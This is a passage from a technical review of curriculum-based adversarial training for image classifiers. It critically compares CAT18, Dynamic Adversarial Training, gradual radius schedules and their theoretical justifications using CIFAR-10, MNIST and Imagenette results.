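In lesson 7, a batch of 200 contains 25 clean images and 25 adversarial images for each of PGD(1) to PGD(7). The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 trained with mixing classified 73.36% of images correctly under every attack up to PGD(7), compared with 67.48% for the curriculum alone and 45.78% for standard adversarial training. But the mixed model failed almost completely against stronger attacks.

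The last part of CAT18 is quantization, which rounds each pixel value to four bits, or 16 levels, before the image enters the network. The table gives the worst-case accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with and without this rounding. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attacks computed on other models.

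| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Batch mixing, no curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

The left column contains no evidence that the curriculum helps. Training against weak attacks first and strong ones later lowered the CIFAR-10 result by four points, and the same network's result on SVHN fell from 19.59% to 0.00%. Adding batch mixing made the CIFAR-10 result far worse. The headline figure of 65.93% therefore depends on the rounding.

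Cai and colleagues argue that rounding leaves so few distinct images within the radius that a strong attack usually finds one that a weak attack would also have found. The levels are about 16 brightness steps apart, so an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8 steps can move it to at most one neighbouring level. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and even two options per value allow $2^{3072}$ images. The argument may explain why PGD(100) does little more damage than PGD(7) to a model that has learned the end points of PGD(7), but rounding does not protect the model against an attacker who searches for other rounded images.

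Rounding also interferes with the attack's search. A rounded value stays constant when the original varies slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has to use an approximation. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. In 2021, Sitawarin and colleagues found that CAT18 suffers from gradient masking. They left it out of their comparison partly for this reason and partly because the rounding complicates a fair test. The 65.93% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of robustness.

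This also undermines the method's apparent success on clean images. With the ResNet-50, the full method had 88.49% clean accuracy, against 94.31% for ordinary training, which would be a small drop for a robust model. Cai and colleagues attribute the small drop to the clean images in the curriculum and mixed batches. But a model that trains partly on clean images and isn't very robust would have the same small drop.

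*Ignition Phase* includes a newer test of the curriculum on CIFAR-10. Its description of CAT18 covers the lesson loop but not the mixing or rounding, so the result is closer to a test of the ordering itself:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 71.03% | 35.70% |
| CAT18 | 73.02% | 34.61% |
| Clean images first, then full-strength attacks | 72.41% | 36.57% |

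CAT18 gained two points of clean accuracy and lost one point of robust accuracy, about what a trainer might get by adjusting the weight in TRADES. The third row is the paper's own method, which replaces the first 20 of 100 epochs with ordinary training and saves about 17% of the training time. This crude two-stage curriculum was at least as robust as the eight-lesson one, but the differences are small. Standard training's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies from 69.63% to 71.03% between the paper's tables, and all these models have much lower clean accuracy than is usual for adversarially trained ResNets. When the clean phase took up half the training, both clean and robust accuracy were more than three points lower than with no clean phase.

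### Measuring how nearly the attack has converged

In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue against using step counts to measure difficulty, because extra steps can overshoot the maximum. They also found that attacks with the same number of steps differ widely in how close they are to convergence. Their method, Dynamic Adversarial Training (DAT), therefore checks convergence separately for each attacked image.

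The check uses a quantity they call the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). Let $x^0$ be the clean image, $x^k$ the attacked image after $k$ steps and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at $x^k$. If the loss were a straight slope with gradient $g$, moving from $x^k$ to another image $x$ would raise it by $\langle x - x^k, g\rangle$, the sum over pixels of each change times its gradient. FOSC is the largest such rise available within the radius:

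$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle$$

To solve this, write $x - x^k$ as $(x - x^0) - (x^k - x^0)$. The second part doesn't depend on $x$, so it comes out of the maximum:

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^0,\, g\rangle - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

The remaining maximum is easy to find, since the best choice moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Pixel $i$ then contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, $\|g\|_1$:

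$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

Both terms use this gradient to estimate an increase in loss. The first is the largest increase that any permitted perturbation could produce, and the second is the increase from the current perturbation. Their difference is never negative, and it is zero when every pixel either has zero gradient or has already been changed by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss.

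For two pixels, ε = 0.1 and a constant gradient of (3, −1), the first term is always 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4.

- At the clean image the change is (0, 0), so $c = 0.4$.
- With the first pixel at its upper edge the change is (0.1, 0), which already gains 0.3, so $c = 0.1$.
- With the second pixel at its lower edge as well, the change is (0.1, −0.1), which gains 0.4, so $c = 0$.

FOSC can also detect overshooting. In the earlier two-pixel example, with its curved loss and radius of 8 levels, $c$ is 4.8 at the clean image, 19.2 at the FGSM point and 0 at the true maximum. Ranking by step count would treat the FGSM point as harder than the clean image, even though the loss is lower at the FGSM point.

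DAT stops the attack on each image once $c$ falls to a threshold, which decreases over the epochs $t$:

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - t\,\frac{c_{\max}}{T'},\; 0\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set $c_{\max} = 0.5$ and $T' = 100$, and train for 120 epochs. At epoch 50, the attack on an image stops once $c$ is 0.25 or less. From epoch 100, the threshold is zero, and the attack normally takes all ten steps, as in standard adversarial training.

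"On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training" gives two main reasons for training against weak attacks first and strong ones later. Both rely on the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a measure of how well an attack has converged, where lower values mean better convergence. First, when attacked CIFAR-10 test images were sorted into 20 groups by FOSC, groups with a lower FOSC had a higher loss and a lower accuracy. Second, in standard adversarial training, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model overfits to strong attacks early on.

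FOSC measures attack strength only indirectly, because it scales with the gradient. If a model's loss is almost flat around an image, $c$ is close to zero before the attack has changed any pixels. The low values at epoch 10 could therefore reflect small gradients early in training rather than especially strong attacks. Gradient masking can also make $c$ small, which would cause DAT to stop the attack too soon.

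Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that avoids this difficulty, replacing the attack in the first 20 of 120 epochs with FGSM and using PGD for the rest. Final robust accuracy rose, and so did the share of late attacks with a FOSC below 0.1, from under 30% to over 35%. Starting with a weak attack therefore improved robustness, at least as measured by PGD, whether or not FOSC is the right way to measure weakness.

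### Theoretical arguments for the order

Wang and colleagues also prove that DAT converges under certain assumptions. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most δ, then after $T$ weight updates

$$G_T \le 4\sigma\,(A\Delta/T)^{1/2} + 2B^2\delta/\mu$$

Here $G_T$ is the expected squared gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, averaged over the updates. It is small when training has nearly settled. On the right, σ bounds the noise from using batches, Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and the constants $A$ and $B$ limit how fast the gradients change. The first term shrinks as training goes on, leaving the second, which is proportional to how far the attacks are from converging.

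The constant μ comes from assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the input, so that within the radius it curves downward in every direction and has a single peak. Ordinary networks violate this assumption. A network with the common ReLU activation is linear on small regions of the input space, so its cross-entropy loss there curves upward or is flat. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by linking it to distributionally robust optimisation, a related problem in which a penalty on large changes can make the loss concave, but the adversarial loss here has no such penalty.

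Even if the assumption held, the theorem wouldn't be a reason to start with weak attacks. Its bound improves as δ shrinks, so it is best when every attack is strong from the beginning. The theorem is a reason to use accurate attacks late in training, but standard adversarial training already does that. It also covers only whether training converges, not whether the resulting model is accurate on new images.

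In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove, for linear and more general models, that training on hard instances gives worse generalisation than training on easy ones, and that the gap widens with the perturbation radius. This fits the suspicion that hard examples cause overfitting. However, the result concerns which examples a model trains on, and both CAT18 and DAT end with the strong attacks.

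A theory of the ordering itself comes from Shi and Liu, in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*. They treat the attacked images at each iteration $t$ as a new distribution $P_t$ and derive an upper bound on the final model's error under attack. One of its terms is

$$J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,W(P_{t-1}, P_t)$$

where $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance by which the images must move to turn one distribution into the other. Large jumps in the attacked images between iterations make the bound worse. Shi and Liu conclude that a small radius helps while the model is changing quickly, and that the radius should grow once the model settles.

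Shi and Liu apply this to CAT18 and DAT by treating both as indirect ways to control the radius. This is reasonable for DAT, which stops an attack before the pixels have moved far. It doesn't suit CAT18, where PGD(1) already moves almost every pixel by the full radius and later lessons can only move them less. Shi and Liu tested neither method. They compared standard training with friendly adversarial training, which fits the attack to each example, and found a smaller $J$ with the latter. A smaller upper bound makes lower error plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

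### DAT's results and the AutoAttack re-test

Wang and colleagues compared DAT with standard adversarial training and with CAT18's step-counting curriculum on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a small eight-layer network and a WideResNet. The last column shows results for a 30-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares class scores directly instead of using the cross-entropy loss.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
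|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Small network, step counting | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Small network, DAT | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, step counting | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet, DAT | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the small network, DAT improved clean accuracy by almost six points and also improved robust accuracy. Step counting improved clean accuracy just as much, so the gain came from starting with weak attacks, not from FOSC. FOSC may account for the extra two points of accuracy under PGD.

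On the WideResNet, DAT lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. It raised accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD but by only half a point under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Increasing β from 1 to 2 in TRADES, without a curriculum, had a similar effect, lowering clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raising PGD accuracy by 3.5. Starting with weak attacks raised clean accuracy only on the small network, perhaps because a small network struggles to learn from strong attacks at the outset, while a wide one has enough capacity to do so.

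Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with AutoAttack. For every method, they kept the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, so robust overfitting late in training could not lower the standard version's score. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet whose images have a higher resolution than CIFAR's.

| Data, network and radius | Standard: clean / AutoAttack | DAT: clean / AutoAttack |
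|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-20, 8/255 | 80.67% / 45.19% | 81.83% / 42.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, 8/255 | 86.18% / 49.72% | 86.72% / 45.38% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-20, 8/255 | 51.76% / 21.93% | 54.65% / 20.85% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10, 8/255 | 60.77% / 24.54% | 54.71% / 20.35% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-20, 16/255 | 63.66% / 23.78% | 57.28% / 18.94% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34, 16/255 | 49.10% / 28.00% | 66.20% / 30.30% |
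| MNIST, small network, 0.3 | 98.07% / 85.47% | 98.93% / 92.24% |
| MNIST, small network, 0.45 | 11.22% / 11.22% | 97.98% / 65.71% |

DAT had lower robust accuracy than standard training in every CIFAR test. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, its robust accuracy was 4.3 points lower and its clean accuracy only half a point higher, a much worse trade-off than changing β would give. Sitawarin and colleagues were comparing DAT with their own methods, but they used its published schedule for the CIFAR tests at 8/255. Two changes from the 2019 tests could explain the reversal. The re-test used AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, and it stopped standard training at the right epoch, which improves its results. Because the re-test made both changes at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

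The clearest gains came where standard training had failed. On MNIST at a radius of 0.45, the standard model gave every image the same label, even with a different optimiser, learning rate or random seed, while DAT trained successfully. On Imagenette, the standard model's clean accuracy was only 49.10%, and DAT improved both clean and robust accuracy. A large radius alone doesn't predict such gains, since DAT had lower clean and robust accuracy than the standard model on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Starting with weak attacks seems to help most when strong attacks prevent the network from learning much.

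*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) used the FOSC schedule to adapt CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, to new tasks using four images per class. Training changed only small matrices added to the frozen model. Training against a fixed-strength PGD attack reduced clean accuracy to 4.80% on photographs of pets and 1.14% on video frames of human actions, compared with 81.98% and 71.85% with the schedule.

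These results are weak evidence about robustness. Umrajkar tested only with 20-step PGD and reports the same robust accuracies at two different radii, 8/255 and 2/255. For the pet images, 44.45% is given as the accuracy at 8/255, but a second table lists it at 2/255 and gives 27.45% at 8/255. The method also adds a loss term that keeps the model's internal representations of clean and attacked images similar, so the schedule may not be the only thing that prevented the collapse.

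### A curriculum over pixels

*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) bases its curriculum on pixels instead of attack strength. A trained teacher network marks the pixels that matter most to the correct label, and a student network learns to rely on the same ones. The training aims to let only changes to these pixels lower the student's score for the correct class. The curriculum narrows the set from the top 90% of pixels to the top 50% in steps of ten points. Training needs no multi-step attacks and, according to the paper, takes 10–20% of the time of adversarial training.

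They report 90.63% clean accuracy and 54.71% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, both higher than for any other method they list with an AutoAttack result. Their table also includes CAT18 and DAT, but only with the older results from PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Perturbations are restricted to important pixels only during the student's training, and AutoAttack could still change any pixel. The result is therefore stronger evidence than CAT18's original figures, although it doesn't separate the effect of the shrinking pixel set from that of the teacher.

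## How a larger radius roughens the loss, and raising the radius gradually

Unlike CAT18 and DAT, a simpler curriculum raises the radius itself, for example from 0 to 8/255 over the first half of training. The main theoretical argument for this concerns how smoothly the adversarial loss changes with the weights. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that a larger radius makes this loss rougher, so training has more trouble both leaving its starting point and settling at the end.

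### Why the gradient can jump

At each update, the trainer computes the gradient at the current weights and takes a step that should lower the loss. The step is reliable only if the gradient is similar at the new weights. If the loss is smooth in the weights, its gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance between two weight settings, so a short enough step will lower the loss.

Liu and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is smooth. The constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the weights change, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast the same gradient changes as the image changes. For the adversarial loss at radius ε, written $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$, they prove that

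$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

For the proof, let $x_1'$ be the worst-case image for weights $\theta_1$, and $x_2'$ the worst-case image for $\theta_2$. Changing the weights from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ while keeping the image at $x_1'$ changes the gradient by at most $L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$. Changing the image from $x_1'$ to $x_2'$ then adds at most $L_{\theta x}$ times the distance between the two images. Both lie within ε of the clean image, so they are at most 2ε apart.

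As the two weight settings approach each other, the term with $L_{\theta\theta}$ shrinks to zero, but $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ stays the same size. A tiny change in the weights can make a very different perturbation of the image the worst case, and the gradient then jumps, although the loss itself stays continuous.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight θ and one input, $x = 1$. The loss is $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$, which training lowers by making θ negative. The attacker can replace $x$ with any $x'$ from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The loss is highest at $x' = 1+\varepsilon$ when θ is positive and at $x' = 1-\varepsilon$ when θ is negative. Near θ = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is close to $x'/2$, so it jumps from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ as θ goes from negative to positive.

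- At ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent moves θ below zero and the loss keeps falling.
- At ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1. The loss rises on both sides of zero, so its minimum is at θ = 0, where the model is a constant classifier that gives the same output for every input.

The slope jumps by ε in both cases. This is the largest jump the bound allows, because at θ = 0 the slope changes by half a unit per unit of input, and $2\varepsilon \times \tfrac12 = \varepsilon$.

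The kink also keeps gradient descent from settling. At ε = 1.2 and a step size of 0.1, an update from θ = 0.05 overshoots to about −0.07. The next updates move θ back by only about 0.01 each, until it crosses zero and overshoots again. Near a smooth minimum, the steps would shrink as θ approached it.

The constant classifier in this example is also the correct solution, because once ε exceeds 1, the attacker can change the input's sign and the model can't do better than ignore the input. Raising ε slowly would first draw θ below zero and then push it back. Liu and colleagues similarly prove that, for linear classifiers with three or more classes, all-zero weights minimise the adversarial loss at a large enough radius. A gradual increase can improve the final model only if better weights exist and training at the full radius fails to reach them. This can happen in deep networks, because their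 loss isn't convex (bowl-shaped) and training can get stuck.

### How the roughness depends on the attack

The bound limits how far the gradient can jump but doesn't prove that it does jump. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that the worst-case image is itself a function of the weights. If it moves by at most $C$ for each unit of change in the weights, the constant term disappears:

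$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le (L_{\theta\theta} + C\,L_{\theta x})\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

Whether such a $C$ exists depends on how the attack's size is limited. Suppose the two weights of a linear classifier change from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01). If the attacker can change each input value by up to 0.1, the best attack changes both by the full 0.1, in directions set by the signs of the weights. Because the second weight changes sign, the attack on the second value switches between +0.1 and −0.1, a jump of 0.2. If the attacker can instead move the input a straight-line distance of up to 0.1, the best attack is parallel to the weight vector, and its second component changes by only about 0.002.

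For linear classifiers, Kanai and colleagues prove that when the perturbation's straight-line length (L2 norm) is limited, the adversarial loss is smooth on any region that stays away from all-zero weights. When the change to each input value is limited instead (L∞ norm), the loss is smooth only while no weight changes sign. Liu and colleagues' example doesn't show this difference because its model has only one weight, which makes the two limits the same.

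A weaker result holds for deep networks if the worst-case image lies strictly inside the radius and the loss there curves downward in every direction with curvature at least $c$. A small change in the weights then moves this image by at most $L_{\theta x}/c$ per unit of weight change, so the adversarial loss is locally smooth with constant $L_{\theta\theta} + L_{\theta x}^2/c$. A similar result holds when the image lies on the boundary of an $\ell_2$ ball. The proof fails on the boundary of an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which limits the change to each pixel, because that ball has corners.

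The constant grows as $c$ shrinks. Flattening the loss with respect to the input, a common way to improve robustness, could therefore make it rougher with respect to the weights. The constant only gives an upper bound, so this may not happen.

Kanai and colleagues also list reasons the loss may be rough even with a straight-line limit. A network's loss can have several peaks within the radius, and a small change in the weights can make a different peak the highest. PGD may also find different peaks at successive updates. Their analysis shows that the bound does not prove roughness, but roughness is still most likely under the per-pixel limit, which most image experiments use.

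### Slow starts, large final gradients and sharp minima

Liu and colleagues looked for these effects in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. During the first 2,000 weight updates, with a larger radius, gradients were smaller, the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly, and the robust error on training images fell more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, gradients were instead almost zero in ordinary training and grew with the radius.

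A theorem in the same paper limits how often large gradients can occur late in a long run. With an approximation for the noise from using batches, the argument gives

$$P\big(\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon\| > \gamma\,\varepsilon L_{\theta x}\big) < \frac{4}{(\gamma-2)^2} \qquad \text{for } \gamma > 4$$

The published formula has $\gamma^2-2\gamma+4$ in the denominator, but this doesn't follow from the preceding line of the proof. In the corrected form, at most a quarter of the updates have a gradient above $6\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$. The theorem therefore permits large gradients at a large radius but doesn't show that they occur.

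The gradients measured at the end of training also have a simpler explanation. By then, an ordinary network fits nearly all its training images, so its loss and gradients are close to zero. A network trained at 8/255 still misclassifies some attacked images, and these produce gradients even if the loss is smooth.

Liu and colleagues measured roughness more directly with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue λ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Moving the weights a small distance $a$ from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda a^2$, so a large λ means a sharp minimum. The 20 largest eigenvalues grew with the radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The scale of the loss doesn't explain this growth, since the average loss at random weights was nearly the same at radius 0 (2.3034)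 and radius 8/255 (2.3071). Sitawarin and colleagues later used the Hessian to measure how difficult attacks are.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the worst-case image jumps where the loss curves sharply. They moved the trained weights by equal distances in opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two resulting models. Along a random direction, the attacks stayed similar and robust error didn't change. Along the direction of the largest eigenvalue, the attacks became much less alike and robust error rose steeply. This matches what the bound implies, although any direction that changes the model's behaviour a lot will probably change the attacks too.

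Sharp minima are often associated with poor results on new images, but the link is disputed. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum sharper without harming generalisation.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, connect the constant term to robust overfitting by a different argument. They imagine two training runs on sets of $n$ images that differ in only one image, and ask how far apart the final weights can be. If the weights barely differ, the model can't depend much on any single image, and its training and test losses should be close. For a loss that is convex in the weights, and with $\alpha_t$ as the step size at update $t$, they prove that

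$$\text{test loss} - \text{training loss} \le L\Big(2\varepsilon L_{\theta x} + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

on average, where both losses are adversarial and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. The $2L/n$ term shrinks as the number of images grows. The term with ε does not, and it grows with the number of updates $T$. This matches the observation that robust overfitting appears late in training. Deep networks aren't convex, though, and an upper bound can grow without the actual gap growing.

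The same proof suggests that gradual schedules have an advantage, because each update adds to the bound in proportion to the radius used at that update. If the radius rises linearly from zero during the first half of training and then stays constant, its average is three quarters of the final value, so at a constant step size the ε term falls by a quarter. Stopping training earlier also shrinks the term. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) instead reduces the term by changing the optimisation algorithm.

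### Large radii at which training fails

Raising the radius gradually helps most when training at the full radius produces a constant classifier. *MMA Training* (2018) compared fixed-radius training on CIFAR-10 with training that raised the radius linearly from zero over 50 epochs. The robust accuracies below are for attacks at the final training radius. An image counted as robust only if it withstood both repeated PGD attacks on the model itself and attacks computed on other models.

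| Final training radius | Constant radius: clean / robust | Gradual increase: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% / 46.47% | 85.63% / 46.19% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% / 22.73% | 70.68% / 21.72% |
| 24/255 | 10.90% / 9.69% | 58.36% / 9.66% |

With a training radius of 24/255, the constant-radius model did little better than guessing among ten classes, while gradually increasing the radius produced a working classifier. But this classifier was no more robust to attacks at 24/255 than the constant-radius model. It was more robust only to smaller attacks. At 8/255, for example, its accuracy was 41.13%, compared with 10.34% for the constant-radius model. A model trained at 8/255 from the start was more accurate against attacks of that size and had far higher clean accuracy.

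*MMA Training* explains the failure through the margin, the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. When the radius is smaller than the margin, lowering the adversarial loss raises a lower bound on the margin. When the radius is larger, lowering the loss raises only an upper bound, so the margin may not grow. Margins are close to zero at the start of training, so a small initial radius is more likely to enlarge them.

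On MNIST, raising the radius gradually does make models robust at the full radius. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that training from random weights failed above a radius of about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate didn't help, nor did starting from an ordinarily trained model. But after five more epochs of training at 0.4, a model robust at 0.3 reached 90% robust accuracy at the larger radius under 200-step PGD. Raising the radius from zero by 0.01 per epoch gave 91%, and both models had 98% clean accuracy. The network could therefore be robust at 0.4, but training from random weights had failed to find a robust solution.

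Shaeiri and colleagues also plotted the adversarial loss along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. When training started from random weights, the curve was convex at small radii but not at large ones. When it started from a model already robust at radius 0.3, the curve was close to convex even at large radii.

They had less success on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. After five extra epochs at 16/255, a model trained at 8/255 had 75% clean accuracy and 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 87% and 18% for a model trained only at 8/255. They also tried several linear and exponential schedules that raised the radius from zero, but the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

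Apparent success at a very large radius can also come from gradient masking. One of Shaeiri and colleagues' MNIST models, trained at a radius of 0.5, had 80% robust accuracy under the attack used in training but 30% under 1,000-step PGD with smaller steps. A version of PGD that followed the gradient instead of its sign lowered this to between 14% and 20%. Real robustness is impossible at a radius of 0.5 because that is half the brightness range. The model trained at 0.4 withstood the stronger attacks.

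Training against one-step attacks fails differently at large radii. At a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured 74.87% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD for a method called MultiGrad. A constant classifier, by contrast, performs poorly on both clean and attacked images.

### Schedules for the radius

Liu and colleagues raise the radius according to one of two formulas. With $d$ as the current epoch and $D$ as the length of the training period,

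$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d) = (\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D} + \varepsilon_{\min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d) = \tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min}) + \varepsilon_{\min}$$

Both schedules cap the radius at the target value. For CIFAR-10, the target is 8/255, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0 and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 16/255. In a 200-epoch run, both schedules therefore reach 8/255 at epoch 100 and stay there. At epoch 50, the linear schedule is at 4/255 and the cosine schedule is at about 2.3/255.

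Periodic adversarial scheduling repeats this increase. It divides the 200 epochs into periods of 100, 50 and 50, and at the start of each it resets the learning rate and returns the radius to zero. It saves the model at the end of each period and combines the predictions of the three saved models. Training takes no more computation than before, but each prediction requires running three networks.

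Other schedules start with a radius above zero. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) holds the radius at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then raises it linearly to 16/255. The constant phase is meant to build robustness quickly, and the later increase is meant to keep training stable. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 85.32% clean accuracy and 58.04% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.36% and 56.17% for a strong existing method. The full method also uses separate losses for attacks that do and don't change what a person would see, so the schedule may account for little of the gain.

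Certified training, which aims for provably robust models, also uses such schedules. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), the radius starts at zero and rises exponentially, then linearly, to stabilise the start of training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) applies a radius schedule to models that have already had ordinary training.

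### Results at the usual radii

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two robust errors come from 100-step versions of AutoAttack's PGD attacks, one with the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE) and one with the DLR loss (APGD-DLR). Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Network and final model | Radius in training | Clean error | APGD-CE error | APGD-DLR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
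| ResNet-18, single model | Constant | 18.62% | 57.26% | 56.60% |
| ResNet-18, single model | Linear | 18.55% | 55.69% | 55.45% |
| ResNet-18, resets and three models | Constant | 21.00% | 50.29% | 50.98% |
| ResNet-18, resets and three models | Linear | 20.26% | 49.73% | 50.68% |
| VGG, single model | Constant | 28.25% | 58.18% | 58.65% |
| VGG, single model | Linear | 23.56% | 57.74% | 58.39% |
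| VGG, resets and three models | Constant | 28.33% | 55.45% | 56.56% |
| VGG, resets and three models | Linear | 21.88% | 54.32% | 55.63% |

For the single ResNet-18, the linear schedule lowered APGD-CE error by 1.6 points and barely changed clean error. The full periodic method lowered APGD-CE error by 7.5 points, from 57.26% to 49.73%, but 7.0 of those points came from the resets and three-model ensemble at a constant radius, and about half a point came from the schedule. The resets and ensemble also raised clean error by 2.4 points, and the schedule reversed less than a third of that increase.

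The schedule helped the clean accuracy of the VGG network most. VGG is an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. A single VGG model's clean error fell by 4.7 points, while its robust error hardly changed. DAT had a similar effect on a small eight-layer network. In both cases, an easier start helped a network that otherwise learned ordinary images poorly.

The scheduled models may have done better because they suffered less from robust overfitting. In the runs without resets, Liu and colleagues tested the weights from the final epoch. By then the constant-radius models had trained at the full radius for all 200 epochs, and the scheduled models for only 100. Keeping the weights from the best epoch could give the same benefit without a schedule.

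Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared a constant radius with one raised gradually at the start of training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs and kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. With a constant radius, the model had 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% AutoAttack accuracy. Raising the radius linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs gave clean accuracies of 82.64% to 82.78% and AutoAttack accuracies of 48.17% to 48.48%, so a short warm-up made no real difference. They also found that a small change in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could shift robust accuracy by more than seven points, so gains of one or two points between differently tuned methods mean little.

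Their result doesn't rule out a benefit from a longer schedule, since Liu and colleagues' schedule took half the training time to reach the full radius. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) also used a long easy phase, training with a radius of 4/255 until epoch 80 and then giving each image its own radius. Compared with using individual radii from the start, this raised clean accuracy from 84.39% to 86.85% and AutoAttack accuracy from 53.87% to 54.16%. A second variant gained 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points under AutoAttack. This is better evidence for a long easy phase than Liu and colleagues' single-model results, because clean accuracy rose by more than two points with no loss under AutoAttack. The comparison doesn't show whether the same phase would help when every image ends at the same radius.

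On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, Liu and colleagues' schedules improved both clean and robust accuracy without an ensemble. The linear schedule cut clean error from 1.56% to 1.06% and APGD-CE error from 15.18% to 13.91%. It also cut error under the gradient-free Square Attack, from 19.58% to 17.05%. Both models had higher error under Square Attack than under APGD-CE, which is a sign of gradient masking by Athalye and colleagues' criteria.

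The schedules also worked across a wider range of learning rates than a constant radius did. Gradually raising the learning rate instead of the radius was less reliable, and some runs failed to converge. The schedules' advantage was clearest in narrow networks. When Liu and colleagues cut the MNIST network to a quarter or an eighth of its usual width, training at a constant radius of 0.4 failed, while both schedules still produced competitive models. They attribute such failures to dead layers, in which every ReLU unit outputs zero for every training image. A dead layer makes the output immune to any attack, but it blocks the gradient to all earlier layers, so training can't recover.

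## Capping the difficulty of attacks to smooth the loss

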